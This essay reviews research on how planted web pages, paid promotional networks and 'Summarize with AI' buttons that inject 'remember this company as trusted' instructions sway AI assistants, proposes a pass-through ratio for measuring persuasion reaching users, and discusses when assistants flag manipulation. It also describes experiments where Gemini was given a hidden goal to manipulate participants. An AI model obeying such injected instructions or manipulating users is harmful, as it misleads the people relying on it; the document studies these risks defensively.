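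Podqi gains if brands worry about fake shops, and it wrote the test questions. Those about regional websites and international delivery produced risky sites in 16% of answers. Some errors did not involve manipulation, because the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that have none. The test can't show how many people clicked on a link or lost money. Between two rounds in the same month, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%, so these figures may soon be out of date.

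Fraudsters also took advantage of the closure of Russell & Bromley, a British retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. Futurism reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver then found ChatGPT recommending fraudulent copies of the retailer's site to someone who asked for popular bags.

### The trade in recommendations

Much of the text written to influence assistants promotes ordinary businesses. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for assistants to find. They paid a vendor for two articles about an invented company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other brands those accounts promoted. They found 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparent advertisements on three content platforms. Only the two articles they ordered are certainly paid advertising,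 and they inferred the rest from titles and posting patterns. A human checker agreed with their labels for 89% of 153 sampled articles.

Most of the articles sell everyday goods and services, such as bicycles and exam courses. Health products account for 17% of the articles for lesser-known clients. The most common format is now a ranked list that answers a buyer's question and puts the client at the top. One page that an assistant cited compares liver pills and ends with advice for patients to choose a brand such as the client's and keep taking it. The accounts have almost no human audience (a median of nine followers on the video platform Bilibili), so they depend on search engines and assistants to find their articles.

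Tang and colleagues put nine buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that names the client raises it to 20%, though this last figure includes genuine news coverage. Wenxin cited the network's accounts most, at 18%, mainly through a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Tang and colleagues also asked about the product categories of 14 heavily promoted clients. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time.

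It is unclear how much of this the articles caused. Answers named a client 59% of the time when a cited page did, and 15% of the time when none did, but some clients also attract independent coverage, and nobody measured how often assistants named them before the campaigns. Clients with more articles did not appear in more answers. Assistants mentioned one stock-advisory client's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers about its reliability, despite articles defending it.

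Assistants can treat the same claim differently. Many of the network's articles about one client, a bicycle brand, describe a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among road bike makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion, much as an assistant would if it flagged the supplement article as advertising.

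The trade drew national attention in China in March 2026. Tang and colleagues describe a consumer-rights programme on state television that showed a paid service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Chinese law requires advertising to be recognisable as such, and the internet regulator has since listed malicious marketing of this kind as a form of data poisoning. The number of accounts posting advertisements each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the articles changed. The share of Bilibili titles that were rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles in the form of a buyer's question became more common. This may be evasion or a change in what clients order.

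Companies that buy such services may not get much for their money. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that optimisation rewrites produced no significant gains in ranking, and notes that an earlier, more successful attempt used unverified or fabricated clinical claims. If the fabrications explain that success, optimisation rewards dishonest companies more than honest ones that improve the wording of their pages. Poor evidence seems common on optimised pages. *GEO-Flag* (2026) estimates that more than 65% of the citation links on pages its detector classed as optimised have low verifiability.

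Some companies write to the assistant's memory instead of trying to persuade it. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links in 60 days of email traffic. The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one sent the user's assistant a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is prompt injection rather than persuasion, but the instruction arrives in the user's own message, so a rule that web pages have no authority would not stop it.

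All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft also sells security software that can detect such links. Still, these cases support part of Schlichtkrull's prediction that advertisers would target assistants' memories.

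### Why models are taken in

Repetition can sway a language model even when it adds no evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites Schuster and colleagues, who tested 13 models with downloadable weights and found that repeating a claim can reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. It also cites an experiment by Naphade, who found that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh distinct evidence for another. The Chinese network produces this kind of repetition on a large scale. Of the Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baidu's platform under the same title, 49% did so within an hour. A model that treats the two copies as independent sources counts the same advertisement twice.

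A lack of better sources probably matters as much. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that assistants give more inaccurate information when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. This would help explain why Podqi found risky sites about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, from Ahrefs, a seller of search-marketing tools, tested an invented brand that had an official FAQ but no established reporting about it. Despite the FAQ, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode repeated the founder's name and the location from a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium.

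*The Popular Get More Popular* found that models also favour well-known brands, often putting them into search queries before reading any pages. This may protect users from unknown fraudulent brands, but it also puts honest new ones at a disadvantage.

Shopping agents react to promotion when they can recognise it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made it much more likely to. This penalises sellers who label their advertising honestly and gives them a reason to disguise it as a review. Whoever awards the "Overall Pick" badge also has a lot of influence over what agents choose.

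The weakness comes partly from the software around the model. The three agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests used the same language model, but when the search returned a page with an altered preview, the fake content appeared in 51% of Co-STORM's reports and 38% of OmniThink's. Co-STORM stored every preview it retrieved, while OmniThink kept only the passages most relevant to each part of its report.

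### Do newer models do better?

Recent commercial assistants resist state propaganda fairly well. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Half of the questions were worded as if the falsehood were true. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

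The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave users helpful context and links.

The chatbots' results look far better than those in Schlichtkrull's test, where models from 2024 and 2025 rejected only about 11% of the planted documents. The chatbots may have done better partly because they were newer, but there are other possible reasons. They could search for contrary evidence, and NewsGuard had chosen falsehoods that its researchers could disprove, whereas few people will have investigated a particular knee supplement. Bad sources may still have misled the chatbots at times, since state-aligned websites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

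Larger models are not reliably better at leaving out planted documents. In Schlichtkrull's test, the largest Llama 3.1 model included 95% of them and the smallest 78.3%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro included fewer than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (73.3% against 93.3%). *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that shopping agents' behaviour changed when a company upgraded its model, but the change was not necessarily an improvement. Tang and colleagues tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT, so their results don't settle whether newer models do better. A convincing answer would require testing several generations of models on the same planted pages, mixed with honest ones.

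Even with good test questions, some answers are hard to score. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it, and repeated the story in detail. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking. Wack thought the caveat was better than nothing, but doubted that it does much good after the answer has repeated the false story so much.

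## How can one measure how much persuasion reaches the user?

Wack doubts that Meta AI's late caveat did much good, but testing this would require studying readers, because the answer's text doesn't show how it affected them. Counting repeated claims would not help, since the count would be the same if the answer had opened with a rebuttal. In the knee-pain example, the count would include the nine-in-ten figure whether the assistant repeats it, attributes it or flags it, even though a flag may leave the user thinking worse of the supplement than before.

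Researchers could instead sort answers by whether they endorse, attribute or rebut the claim. This is an improvement, but it still describes the text and not its effect on readers, who may treat "according to one online review" as a reason for doubt or may hardly notice it.

There is no accepted measure of how much of a page's persuasion reaches the user through an assistant. Even for cases where the AI itself tries to manipulate someone, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation standards "still nascent". The pass-through ratio described next is therefore a proposal, though experimenters have already tried most of its parts.

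### A proposed pass-through ratio

An experimenter asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the supplement relieves knee pain, then randomly divides them into three groups. The control group reads something irrelevant, such as an article about gardening. The page group reads the supplement article. The assistant group reads the answer an assistant wrote after reading the supplement article. Everyone then rates the claim again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, so it is positive when someone moves towards the supplement article's claim.

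Pass-through ratio = (shift via assistant − shift in control) / (shift from page − shift in control)

Suppose the average shift is 2 points in the control group, 14 in the page group and 8 in the assistant group. The ratio is (8 − 2) / (14 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the article's persuasive effect reached people through the assistant. A ratio of 1 means that the assistant's answer persuaded people as much as the article did, and 0 means that the answer had no effect. The ratio is negative if the answer rebuts the claim and leaves people believing it less than the control group does. It exceeds 1 if the assistant makes the article more persuasive, perhaps because people trust the assistant more than a web page.

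The control group matters because people's ratings can change without any persuasion, as they reconsider or guess what the experimenter wants. The order of the questions may also matter. In earlier experiments on whether talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, participants explained their belief and their evidence for it before rating it. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests whether this order produced some of the apparent change, and includes a control group that also talks to an AI. In a pass-through experiment, all three groups should answer the same questions in the same order.

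The closest precedent is an experiment on 8,221 American adults by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They had GPT-3, an early language model, write new articles making the same points as six propaganda articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. Of people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original articles and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. With these figures, the formula gives 19.1/23.0, or about 0.83. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best of three outputs on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7% and the ratio to 1.23.

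The 0.83 figure comes from GPT-3 imitating propaganda rather than answering a user's question, so it is not an estimate for today's assistants. Goldstein and colleagues also measured agreement only after people had read the text. Random assignment makes that valid, but measuring agreement both before and after usually gives a more precise result with the same number of people. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is closer to the proposed design in this respect, because its 7,996 readers rated their stance from 0 to 100 before and after reading paragraphs that people had written alone or with AI help. Each reader also saw an off-topic paragraph as a control.

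In practice, an assistant's answer draws on several pages. If the assistant read the advertisement alongside four honest pages, a low ratio might mean only that the honest pages diluted the advertisement's influence. A fourth group that reads all five pages would show whether the assistant protects its users better than reading the same pages directly would.

### How many people the test needs

People react very differently to the same text, so small experiments can easily miss a real effect. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives the number of people needed in each:

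n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (the test's "power"). If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 6-point difference between the assistant group and the control group requires n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 36, or about 270 people per group and a little over 800 in all. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, close to the 392 that the formula gives.

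Detecting an effect takes far fewer people than measuring the ratio precisely. With 270 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.5 would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Narrowing it to between 0.4 and 0.6 would take about 2,500 people per group.

The ratio becomes unstable when the page persuades little, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose the page moves people 1 point more than the control text does, and the assistant's answer moves them 2 points more than the control. The ratio is 2, but with 270 people per group each difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the apparent amplification could be noise. Experimenters could test the pages first and drop those that persuade nobody, or pool the results from many pages. In either case they should report the differences in points next to the ratio.

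### Why a low ratio is not always good

An assistant that ignored every page would get a ratio of zero, but it would also keep the hospital's sound advice from the user. Experimenters therefore need to test true and deceptive pages separately and report the gap between the two ratios. These invented results show why:

| Assistant's behaviour | Ratio on true pages | Ratio on deceptive pages | Gap |
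|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Doubts everything equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Usually tells them apart | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Experimenters need to test pages with good evidence as well as deceptive ones, because on deceptive pages alone, an assistant that doubts everything would look almost as good as one that can tell the pages apart. They also need to report both ratios as well as the gap between them. An assistant with ratios of 1.0 for good evidence and 0.6 for deception has the same gap as one with 0.4 and 0, but the first passes on most of the deception and the second withholds most of the good evidence.

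The true and deceptive pages also need to be similar in topic and style. Otherwise an assistant could score well by trusting hospitals and distrusting shops, even though it would wrongly reject true claims from shops. Pages that are misleading without being false need a different standard. If an article cites three favourable trials and omits five unfavourable ones, a sensible target for the user's belief is what people believe after reading about all eight.

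A rating of whether the supplement works would also miss some of the manipulation. "Will not wait" is meant to make the reader hurry, and someone could buy the supplement that evening without becoming any more confident that it works. The experimenter should also ask how likely people are to buy it and how soon.

### Changing sides and changing strength

Many experiments record only whether people accept the AI's suggestion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) separates a "belief switch", changing sides, from a "belief shift", how far someone moves towards or away from the AI's position. In the study, 304 people rated statements on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be left at 50, rated them again after reading an AI response, and said which side they thought the AI had taken.

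They subtract 50 from each rating, so that the sign shows which side the person is on. A switch occurs when the ratings before and after have opposite signs. The shift is the later rating minus the earlier one, multiplied by +1 if the AI supports the statement and by −1 if it opposes it. If an assistant recommends the supplement and a user's rating of it rises from 60 to 85, the shift is 25 but there is no switch. A rise from 45 to 55 is a switch with a shift of only 10, so counting switches alone would record this change and miss the larger one.

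The two measures also gave different results for tone. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone had the largest overall effect. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs, but they made fewer people change sides. Across all responses, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, grew more convinced of a view they shared with it in 28.7%, and became less sure of an opposing view in 9.0%. Their beliefs did not change in 22.1%.

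In the remaining 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. The share fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues measured movement relative to the position people thought the AI had taken. A pass-through experiment needs the same comprehension question, because a muddled answer could produce a low ratio just by confusing people.

Asking users whether an assistant influenced them would be easier, but they may not know. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted a false answer about a video without checking the video. Their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the AI was misleading them.

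Measuring beliefs before the first source and after each one can show which of several sources had an effect. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same controversial topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. The material favoured one side or was balanced. Participants rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two sources. About 41% ended with the same attitude, 25% held their original view more strongly, 17% held it less strongly and 17% changed sides.

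Wang and colleagues give only weak evidence for their finding that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the search results first. The difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation, and in their statistical model it applies to attitudes at the first measurement, before anyone had read or heard anything. It more likely reflects a chance difference between the groups than an effect of the order. The study has better evidence on the effect of biased content. For example, a one-sided podcast in favour of a position, heard first, raised support for it by 0.64 points more than a balanced podcast did, although the confidence interval almost included zero.

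### Google DeepMind's measures of manipulation

The largest of these studies separates how often an AI uses manipulative tactics from how well it changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. In the health experiments, which resemble the knee-pain example, participants chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects, and rated their preference from 0 to 100.

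Some participants then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while others flipped over cards with written arguments. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version of the experiment, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it no tactics and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants rated the options again and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement.

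"Efficacy" is the effect on whether people changed sides, grew more convinced, or acted on their view, compared with those who read the cards. "Propensity" is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The researchers measured propensity only in the conversations on public policy. It was 30.3% when they told Gemini to manipulate and 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly in how far they changed minds on public policy.

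Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less belief change, while maligning other groups was correlated with more. Gemini may have used fear with people who were already resisting, but the correlations are still a reason not to judge an assistant by counting alarming phrases. An answer that drops "will not wait" but keeps the nine-in-ten figure would do better on such a count and could persuade just as well.

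In these experiments, Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Its effect was measured against people who read one-sided cards. They correspond to the page group in the proposed design, and there was no group that read nothing relevant. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means that Gemini did as well as the cards, which may have been very persuasive. In the health experiments, the cards were presented as reviews from focus groups, and Akbulut and colleagues found them unusually effective. Gemini with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing preferences less often than these cards did, but this doesn't show that people are hard to mislead about supplements.

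The experiments also tested an AI that was instructed to persuade, which is different from one that relays a web page without that goal. According to King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind has published everything needed to repeat the studies, so the materials should be easy to adapt. A researcher could remove the hidden goal, let the model read a planted page, and add a group that reads nothing about the supplements. The test would still be limited because, as King notes, behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

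Some users let the assistant shop for them and so never form beliefs about the products it buys. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures influence on the assistant itself, as the price difference that would cancel out the effect of a seller's wording. For GPT-4o, saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product, rather than that one in ten returns it, was worth 22.3% of the price. Rewriting a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as 9.6 out of 10 was worth nothing. This measure is convenient for shopping agents, but it can't replace tests on people when the assistant only gives advice.

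### What AI summaries do to readers

A summary can change opinions without adding any information. Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved about 0.4 points towards the summary's position on a six-point scale, equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

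Summaries of harms also made people less willing to consume the product and more willing to restrict it. The effects of the benefit summaries on both outcomes were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had told the model to be one-sided, so ordinary summaries probably have less influence. On the other hand, participants could not click through to the sources.

This experiment also shows where the pass-through ratio fails. A balanced page of results may not move the average reader either way, which would make the ratio's denominator zero, but the one-sided summary still moved people. The summary created that bias instead of passing it on, and only the difference in points would reveal it.

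Models also change the tone of what they summarise without being asked. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had a language model label texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and found that the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. They also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews.

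The university describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference was 32 percentage points, which made them about 62% more likely in relative terms. The figure is also a poor guide to typical summaries, because the researchers chose products where the summary had changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals seem to be rare. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), only about 1–2% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. Summaries more often turned a positive review into a neutral one. All the models were small or old, so current assistants may well do better.

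*Soft Deception by Design*, by contrast, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for poor hotels and those with few reviews. Whether a summary is more or less positive than its source probably depends on the system that writes it as well as on the model.

Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that Amazon's system for summarizing reviews could make fake reviews more influential than they would be on their own. The system picks out topics that many reviews mention, scores the tone of the reviews that mention them, and has a small language model turn the scores into a paragraph. People who write fake reviews tend to praise the same general merits at length, so their reviews are more likely to mention the chosen topics. The summary therefore gives fake reviews more weight than the average star rating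 does, since the average counts every review equally.

Products likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than their star ratings would suggest. After Amazon introduced the summaries, these products rose in the sales rankings by around 20%, while products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, fell by around 10%. Zhai and Ching had to infer which products had fake reviews, and other changes on Amazon could have affected sales. But the pattern in the summaries disappeared among expensive products, where fake reviews cost more to buy, which supports their explanation. If they are right, a pass-through ratio for these summaries could exceed 1 even though the system worked as its designers intended.

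### Simulated users and AI judges

Testing on people becomes expensive as the number of assistants and pages grows. Comparing ten assistants on 100 pages would take 324,000 people, because each page would need ten assistant groups, a page group and a control group, with 270 people in each. Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person read several pages, but they would save far more by having language models play the users.

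Simulated users can mislead an experimenter even when their average response is about right. In *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025), a model's reported beliefs after reading an advertisement were very close to the average of 55 people but varied less. An experimenter who used simulated users to plan a study could therefore badly underestimate how many people it needs. If the simulated standard deviation were 12.5 points instead of 25, the formula would give 68 people per group instead of 270. Low variation could also hide a minority of users whom the page strongly persuades, who may be the people who most need protection.

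Models can also be wrong about how people will react. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested AI rewrites of partisan headlines on American readers. The rewrites made readers more receptive to the other side's news, but the models overestimated this effect. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behave differently in conversation.

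Simulated users may distort the pass-through ratio, because they are language models and text from another language model may influence them more or less than it would influence a person. The errors would cancel out if simulated users overreacted to the page and to the assistant's answer by the same factor, but there is no reason to expect this. Measuring the error would require a test that gives people and simulated users the same pages and answers.

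AI judges only have to classify text, which is easier than predicting beliefs, but they still need checking. Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge with 5,401 human annotations of 499 responses, and used it only on public policy because they had not validated it in the other areas. Small errors can add up when a judge compares two texts. If it mislabelled 5% of texts at random, nearly 10% of faithful summaries would seem to have changed their source's tone.

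Combining AI judges with experiments on people may be the least expensive trustworthy method. The judges could sort thousands of answers by whether they endorse, attribute, rebut or omit a claim, while the experiments measure how far each kind of answer shifts belief. Multiplying how often an assistant gives each kind of answer by how far that kind shifts belief, then adding the results, would give a rough estimate of its effect without testing every answer on people. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments periodically, because the estimate would go out of date as models change how they word their answers.

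## When should an assistant warn its user, and do warnings work?

A flag has greater drawbacks than the other kinds of answer. It takes up the user's attention, and a wrong one casts suspicion on an honest author, so flags are justified only if they change what users believe or do often enough. Assistants seldom use them at present. In Podqi's shopping test, only 9% of the answers that included a risky site warned against it. But an assistant that flagged every sales pitch would soon be tiresome.

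### When a flag is worth its cost

Before flagging a page, an assistant has to weigh how likely the page is to be manipulative, how much the user could lose, whether the user would notice the problem unaided, and what the flag itself costs. An inequality puts these together:

Flag if p × r × H > (1 − p) × F + I

Here p is the probability that the page is manipulative, H is the loss if the user acts on it, and r is how far the flag lowers the chance of that loss. F is the harm of flagging a page that isn't manipulative, and I is the harm of interrupting the user. The rule can be rearranged to say that the assistant should flag the page when p is greater than (F + I) / (rH + F).

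Suppose the user with knee pain is about to spend £20 on a useless supplement, and a flag would give them an even chance of changing their mind (r = 0.5). If a false accusation does £5 of harm and an interruption costs 50p, the assistant should flag the article when the probability of manipulation is above 37%.

Now suppose an assistant summarising the user's inbox finds an email that appears to come from their bank. According to the email, the bank will lock the account tonight unless the user follows a link and confirms their details. If this is phishing (a fake message meant to steal passwords or money), the user could lose £2,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, so even a faint suspicion justifies a flag.

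A flag adds little if the user can already see the problem. Someone who pastes in a page with "Advertisement" printed across the top doesn't need the assistant to repeat it. If the flag lowered their chance of buying by only 5 percentage points, the threshold for the supplement would be 92%. But users don't usually see the pages an assistant finds for them, so they depend more on its flags.

The harm of a false accusation is the hardest to estimate. If a small business lost some of its reputation as well as the sale, and the harm were £50 instead of £5, the threshold would rise to 84% for the supplement but only about 5% for the email. Much of this harm falls on the author, and an assistant that owed loyalty only to its user might not count that part. But the user also loses something when a false flag turns them away from an honest page.

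### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pages are manipulative, rather than the 100 in the earlier example about accusing authors. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so 27% of its flags are right. An assistant that read 50 such pages a day would raise about three flags, and on average fewer than one would be right.

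Flagging only high-stakes pages can help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pages ask for money, passwords or a decision about medicine, and these include 10 of the 20 manipulative ones. With the same error rates, the assistant would raise 9 correct flags and 4 or 5 false ones, so about two-thirds would be right. The user would see about 14 flags instead of 67. But the assistant would not flag the other 10 manipulative pages, 9 of which it could have caught.

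This improvement depends on manipulation being more common among high-stakes pages. If only 2 of the 100 were manipulative, the share of correct flags would stay at 27%. The user would get fewer flags, though, and each would be about something important enough to justify more false alarms.

Before warning the user, the assistant can also search for evidence on the main claim of each page it suspects. If this second check confirmed 90% of the manipulative pages and cleared 90% of the honest ones, about 16 correct flags and 5 false ones would remain, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, but an honest page about an obscure product might fail both because it reads like advertising and nobody has tested its claims.

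Mistaken warnings do measurable harm. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers considered human-written headlines less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when they were wrongly labeled "AI-generated." The effect tended to be stronger for true headlines. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites Hameleers and Marquart's finding that malicious use of misinformation labels can also make authentic content less credible. A supplement company could therefore gain by planting pages that lead assistants to warn users about an honest competitor.

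### How well models recognise manipulation

Error rates of 10% and 5% are better than most models achieve. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had small models write chatbot replies with and without ten kinds of manipulation, such as hidden product promotion and emotional pressure. They then asked larger models which replies were manipulative. Some of the larger models were told which tactic to look for, and others were given only a general description of manipulation. The last column below applies the larger models' average error rates to 1,000 pages, 20 of them manipulative.

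| Judge | Knew which tactic to look for | Manipulative replies caught | Other replies wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 88% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 82% | 11% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 73% | 10% | 13% |
| o3 | No | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 98% | 66% | 3% |

OpenAI's o3 would be right most often when it raised a flag, but it missed half of the manipulation. Claude Opus 4 missed almost none but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the harmless replies. The newer GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1, since when no tactic was named, it raised fewer false alarms (10% versus 19%) but missed more manipulation (27% versus 20%).

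Srivastav and colleagues consider this a best case, because the manipulation was overt and each reply was meant to contain only one kind. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since a reply written to show one tactic can also contain another. But the judges had only the text, while an assistant can check a page's claims and look up its publisher.

Knowing whose interests a text serves may help a great deal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied company chat assistants that exploit something a customer has disclosed. In one case, an airline's assistant used a customer's lack of money as a reason for them to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Small detectors trained on labelled examples recognised this kind of exploitation from the reply alone with 79% accuracy. General models without such training averaged at most 62%, where guessing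 would have scored 50%. The trained detectors did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data.

The two models that labelled the data knew which option the company was promoting. In cases where the models agreed and the human annotators also agreed, the models' labels matched the human ones 96% of the time. This comparison leaves out the hard cases, so it exaggerates the advantage of knowing what is being promoted, but it still suggests that an assistant should find out who published the supplement article and where its links lead before it judges the wording.

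### Five ways to handle a suspicious source

An assistant that suspects a page or an email is trying to influence its user can say who is behind it, name the tactic, state the missing fact, attribute the claim to its source without comment, or leave the source out without telling the user.

| Form | Supplement article | Phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sponsor or sender | "The supplement's manufacturer appears to have paid for this article." | "This email did not come from your bank." |
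| Name the tactic | "The article uses urgency to hurry you into buying." | "The email threatens to lock your account so that you act quickly." |
| State the missing fact | "None of the trials I found supports the nine-in-ten figure." | "According to your bank's website, it never asks customers to confirm their details by email." |
| Attribute without comment | "One online review reports that nine in ten buyers walked without pain." | "An email says that your bank will lock your account tonight." |
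| Leave it out | The answer doesn't mention the article. | The summary of the inbox doesn't mention the email. |

Researchers have studied sponsorship disclosure the longest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and lowered their opinion of the source and the brand. But *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (2016), a review of 21 studies, found that awareness of disclosures is rather low. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* found that a "Sponsored" label may not alert readers by itself. Adding a warning beforehand strengthened the label's effect, but it also increased reactance, the resentment people feel when someone tries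 to push them. A sentence in an assistant's answer is probably harder to overlook than a small label.

Warnings and labels did little to counter a chatbot's sales pitch in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, most of them with a chatbot's help. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When the chatbot only listed those books first, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% chose one, but the drop was not statistically significant. If the drop was real, disclosure undid about a sixth of the promotion's effect.

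That result doesn't show that labels don't work. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so someone who saw the label and still wanted the book may have chosen well. A label on a useless supplement gives people a better reason to change their minds.

Telling the user who is behind a message also helps more in some cases than in others. The user should not follow the link in an email that falsely claims to come from the bank, whatever else it contains, but the nine-in-ten figure could be true even if the manufacturer paid for the article.

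Naming the tactic works best against the phrase "will not wait", which makes no factual claim the assistant could check. It works less well against the phishing email, because real fraud alerts from banks are urgent too, so a user told only that the email "uses time pressure" may still wonder whether to hurry.

The evidence for stating the missing fact is better. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points out of 100 when it used facts and arguments, but by only 3.8 points when told to persuade without them. Asking the chatbot to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening the effect, and a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. An assistant may therefore be able to correct a false claim in a few sentences. But there is plenty of evidence against popular conspiracy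 theories, while for an obscure supplement the assistant may only be able to report that it found nothing.

Attributing a claim without comment avoids accusing anyone and requires no extra words. It works reasonably well if the attribution reveals the source's interest, as "according to the manufacturer" does. It could do serious harm with the phishing email, because the assistant would be repeating the threat as what looks like its own reminder.

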